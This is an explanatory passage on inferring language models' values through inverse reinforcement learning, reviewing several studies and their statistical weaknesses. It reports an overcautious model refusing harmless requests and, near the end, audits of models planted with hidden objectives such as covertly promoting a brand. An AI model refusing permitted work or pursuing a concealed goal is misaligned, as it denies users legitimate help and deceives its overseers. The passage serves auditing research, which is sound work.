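It works because the observer knew how much the agent would like B if it liked it at all. If that is unknown, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits equally well. The agent's behaviour is consistent with γ = 0.2 and a reward of 1 in B, with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 0.25, or with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.028. If we moved the agent to B, it would gain 1.25, 0.5 or 0.28 respectively. If the move itself subtracted 0.4 from this gain, we should move the agent in the first two cases but not in the third, and how likely each case is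 depends only on the prior. With the extra prior, the observer is uncertain instead of confidently wrong, but more of the same data can't resolve that uncertainty.

A prior on the environment has a similar limit. The demonstrator's choices depend on its own beliefs about the environment, and the observer can't learn those beliefs by watching what follows each action.

Priors on parameters also don't help if the form of the model is wrong. No constant discount factor describes someone who discounts hyperbolically, and no single η describes someone who is careful in one state and careless in another. The observer can add these possibilities only once someone has thought of them. Hong and colleagues report that some earlier work on Bayesian inference in general found that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while other work found that inference is stable under a different measure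 of similarity between models. An observer of human behaviour may find it more useful to repeat the inference under several plausible choice models and see whether the recommended action changes.

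## What has this kind of inference shown about the values of language models?

Since 2024, several research groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers choose the signals that train a model, but they don't know exactly what it ends up valuing. In some ways a language model is easier to study than a person, because researchers can question it thousands of times and train it on a reward of their own choosing to check whether an observer recovers that reward.

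### A language model as the demonstrator

The simplest set-up treats each prompt as a state and each complete answer as an action. The episode ends after one answer, so an answer's Q-value is just its reward, and the discount factor and transition function don't matter. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features,

R(o) = θ · φ(o)

where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the answer o, and θ is the list of weights to be inferred. Some researchers use a small neural network in place of the weighted sum.

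Softmax choice is partly a literal description of language models, which score every possible next word or word piece and pick one by softmax. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) poses choices that the model can answer with a single word or word piece, and interprets the scores as utilities. But any set of nonzero probabilities can come from a softmax over some scores, so the mechanism alone doesn't show that the model has utilities. The paper therefore also uses six indices to test whether the choices conform to axioms of utility theory and related restrictions.

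Most of the other studies examine models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, a separate reward model scores answers, and the language model learns to get high scores without moving too far from a baseline version of itself. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

π_E(o | p) = π₀(o | p) × exp(R(o)/β) / Z(p)

where π₀ is the baseline, π_E the trained model, p the prompt, and Z(p) a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer with access to both versions can therefore recover the reward from the ratio of their probabilities, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt.

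Suppose the baseline gives a toxic answer 20 percent of the time and the trained model 2 percent of the time. The odds of a non-toxic answer have risen from 4 to 49, a factor of 12.25. The formula implies that a non-toxic answer earns β ln 12.25 ≈ 2.5β more reward than a toxic one. This reward describes only what changed during training, since the tendencies the model already had remain in π₀.

### The Alignment Auditor

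In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the Bayesian version of this idea. They trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and then tried to infer that reward by comparing each trained model with its baseline. All seven models were small by current standards. Six had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and the other had 8 billion.

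For each prompt, the observer collects one short answer from the trained model, o⁺, and one from the baseline, o⁻. The reward prior is a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood treats o⁺ as the preferred answer, with probability

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(o⁺) − R(o⁻))))

where α is a fixed number that acts as an inverse temperature. With only two options, this is softmax choice.

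But the trained model never compares the two answers. The observer labels the trained model's answer as preferred because training should have raised the reward on average, even if both answers to a particular prompt are harmless. The ideal training formula still justifies the likelihood. If we shuffle the two answers and ask which one the trained model wrote, the correct probability has exactly this logistic form, with α = 1/β. The observer is learning to tell two models apart, so any difference between them can enter the inferred reward.

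Before training, 12 to 26 percent of the small models' answers to high-risk prompts were toxic, and after training usually 2 percent or less, so both answers in most pairs are non-toxic. A reward that only separated toxic from non-toxic answers would therefore pick out the trained model's answer in at most about 63 percent of pairs. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the inferred reward did so in 75 percent. It must depend on something else, which could be degrees of toxicity or unrelated changes in style.

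There is better evidence that the reward tracks toxicity. The reward ranked a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 83 percent of the time for that model and 92 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a second test, on helpfulness, the figure was 70 percent for both models.

The reported calibration for pairs is harder to interpret. Bou and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so errors in 25 percent of pairs should give a score of at least 0.062, but they report 0.053. They rescale the probabilities before scoring them, which may explain the discrepancy. If so, the accuracy and the calibration describe different predictions.

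### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with independent Gaussians, one for each weight, and use its spread to measure how ambiguous the reward is. They split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrows every time, and they take this as evidence that the ambiguity is disappearing. The logarithm of the posterior's volume is −897 after the five rounds, compared with −196 when they run inference in a single round instead, although the accuracy is about the same (75 and 76 percent).

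Splitting the data can't by itself reduce ambiguity, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in parts. If both procedures used all the data, the difference between their results comes from the approximation. If the single round used less data, the difference may only reflect that.

Approximating the weights with independent Gaussians can also hide the most important kind of ambiguity. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so that the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2, and no amount of data should reduce it. But the approximation can't represent the correlation between the weights. With enough data, it gives each weight a variance of 0.01, and so gives the difference a variance of 0.02. The observer would appear to know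 which feature the model values, even though the data can't be used to distinguish them.

The second stage of the audit looks for inputs where the reward is unreliable. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to prompts, the variance of the reward separated altered prompts from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. The variance also correlated with distance from the training data at 0.989. Much of this follows from how the variance is calculated, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their usual values. The variance can help flag unfamiliar text, but it would do so in much the same way whatever the model valued.

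In the third stage, Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline using the posterior mean as the reward. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but useless as answers. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. So more data helped, although the spread of the posterior doesn't reliably show why.

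### Learning from the hard cases

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method adds a second component to the reward that learns only from these pairs, and it requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores. They prove that this stricter requirement shrinks the set of acceptable reward functions and conclude that it reduces ambiguity.

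The theorem is correct, but it mostly removes ambiguity about scale. Suppose a reward function separates every pair of answers by at least 0.8, and we now require 1.6 for the hard pairs. Doubling the reward function meets the new requirement without changing how it ranks any answers, so every ranking that was acceptable before is still acceptable. A smaller set of reward functions is also no closer to the truth unless it contains the true one.

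The experiments measured the distance between the inferred and true scores after removing differences in average and scale. This distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2. The table shows results from the maximum entropy version of the method for a model with 410 million parameters. F1 measures classification accuracy, and the best score is 1.

| How the method finds hard cases | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
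|---|---|---|
| It treats all pairs alike | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| From toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| From its own uncertain or wrong predictions | 0.802 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the last version has the smallest distance, but the paper's table shows a larger distance than for the ordinary method. The version without labels, which an auditor would need for an unknown objective, became better at classifying answers while its scores moved further from the true reward. In a retraining test, the failure-aware reward reduced toxic answers to about 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for the ordinary method and 4 percent for the true reward. This suggests that a reward can be useful for training without closely matching the original.

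### Recovering a known training signal

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of these reconstructions, inferred rewards from two models with 70 and 410 million parameters. The researchers looked for rewards that separated good answers from bad ones by a wide margin, using non-toxic text as the good examples and toxic text as the bad ones. The inferred rewards classified 84 and 89 percent of test sentences correctly, but the researchers had already selected the examples by toxicity, the property they wanted to find, which is an advantage a real auditor would lack.

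Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved functions performed similarly well but distributed the rewards differently, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. They regard the variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the candidates. That is reasonable for training, but an auditor wants to know which candidate describes the model.

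Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, provide the strongest evidence that the method can recover a training signal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five known reward models. The observer learned to pick out the trained model's answer when it was shown with four answers from the baseline. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones, and agreed with them about which answer was better in 84 to 88 percent of pairs.

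Beigi and colleagues then broke the inferred reward into features people can interpret. For a model that had learned to write long answers, the suspicious features included repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. Penalising such features in an overcautious model cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23 to 8 percent, while it still refused about 91 percent of harmful ones. The observer needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of a fault to find its features, so the method is better at explaining a known problem than discovering a new one.

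### Trade-offs between named values

An observer can start with a short list of values and infer their weights, instead of learning from thousands of unnamed features. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the language model chooses what a speaker would say about it from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

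The psychological model assumes that a speaker makes a softmax choice over a weighted sum of three utilities: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues computed a posterior over the weights, the inverse temperature and the balance the speaker wants to project, where 0 is purely kind and 1 is purely informative. Letting models reason briefly before answering raised this balance by 0.23. Instructions to be kind or informative changed the weights in the expected directions, and did so more strongly than in people.

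They also followed two open models through eight training runs. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to have a more lasting effect than the feedback data or the training method. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are a weak baseline.

The weights are hard to interpret on their own because the utilities have different units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a driver who gives speed a weight of 2 and fuel economy a weight of 1. A short route scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for fuel, a weighted total of −5.6. A highway scores −2.1 and −1.2, a total of −5.4, so the driver takes the highway. If we measure fuel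 in units twice as large, its scores halve and its weight has to double to 2. The driver now seems to care equally about both values, even though every choice is the same. In the politeness model, one utility is a logarithm of a probability and another is a number of stars, so comparing the same weight across models is safer than comparing two weights within one model.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also separate what a value means from how much it matters. Their method first learns from experts how well each action serves each value, then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value. They tested it on simulated firefighters and drivers. Before using it to measure how much weight a language model gives honesty or kindness, researchers would have to agree on what counts as honest or kind. The method also assumes that no agent wants to act against a listed value, which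 is one of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't confirm.

Mistakes can distort these weights too. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) infer preferences and mistakes together, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis proposed. The preferences concern the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The possible mistakes include looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. An observer who ignored these mistakes might conclude that a player is selfish when it has only failed to plan.

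Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 different personas and had them play three games about shared resources. Estimates of a model's preferences and mistakes from one game helped predict its behaviour in the others. But preferences inferred from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. A model may choose the environmentally friendly option when a question is only about the environment, but not when that option costs it money. Testing inferred preferences across situations is therefore more informative than finding a good fit in one.

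### What does the inferred reward represent?

An inferred reward could represent the signal that trained the model, a summary of how the model behaves, or something the model pursues. If researchers know the training signal, they can compare the inferred reward with it, as Beigi and colleagues did. Even a close match doesn't show that the model pursues that signal. A model trained against a toxicity classifier might only have learned to avoid swear words. Avoiding toxicity and avoiding swear words amount to the same thing on most text, so researchers need prompts where they differ, such as a request for a politely worded insult.

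Several of these papers treat retraining as the decisive test, but it is less informative than it looks. For any two language models that give every answer some probability, the formula

R(o) = β × ln(π_E(o | p) / π₀(o | p))

defines a reward that turns the first into the second, if we allow the reward to depend on the prompt. This is true even if the second model never received a reward and simply learned to copy polite text. Successful retraining shows that the inferred reward is sufficient to produce the behaviour, not that the model contains it or that it was the original signal. Beigi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Judges preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's 48 percent of the time, where 50 percent means they can't tell the difference. A method that trained directly on the same pairs, without fitting a separate reward, reached 49.6 percent.

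Retraining a different baseline would be a harder test. In the earlier example, training multiplied the odds of a non-toxic answer by 12.25. If we trained a baseline that is toxic half the time with the same reward and penalty, its share of toxic answers should fall to 1/13.25, or about 7.5 percent. We could compare this prediction with the effect of the true reward on the new baseline. A reward that had picked up quirks of the first model's style would probably do worse.

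For some purposes, it doesn't matter what the reward represents. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) infers a reward from expert demonstrations, using a few features that a developer has named, and then trains a language model on it. Training on the reward improved the model, which is all this use requires.

If a model pursues an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when more of that outcome is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted utilities that predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Then they asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked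 high or low. Other language models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

| Difference between the two prompts | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| Urges the model to do its best, or doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds something harmful, or mentions no outcome | 40.5% |
| Funds a highly ranked outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |

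The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when urged to and worse for a harmful cause, so the tasks and judges were sensitive enough to detect a difference. The fitted utilities summarised the models' choices very well but didn't act as incentives. This doesn't prove that the models have no such preferences. Someone who would rather save lives in one country than another might work equally hard for both, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a utility function fitted to a model's stated choices will govern its behaviour elsewhere.

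Researchers can also intervene inside a model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models that researchers had given hidden objectives, such as promoting a brand of mousse. They found internal features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the planted behaviour appeared. Suppressing these features reduced the behaviour from 100 percent to zero, which shows that they help cause it. Observation alone could not have established this. But suppressing a feature that represents mousse could have the same effect as suppressing one that represents a wish to sell it, since a model has to mention the product to promote it.

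A combined test would be more convincing. An observer could infer a reward function from behaviour, find the internal features that correspond to one of the function's terms, and suppress them. If the model pursues that reward, its choices should change to those the function predicts without that term, including in situations where the model would need a new way to reach the same outcome. Treating each answer as a complete episode leaves such situations out, so the test would need tasks with several steps.
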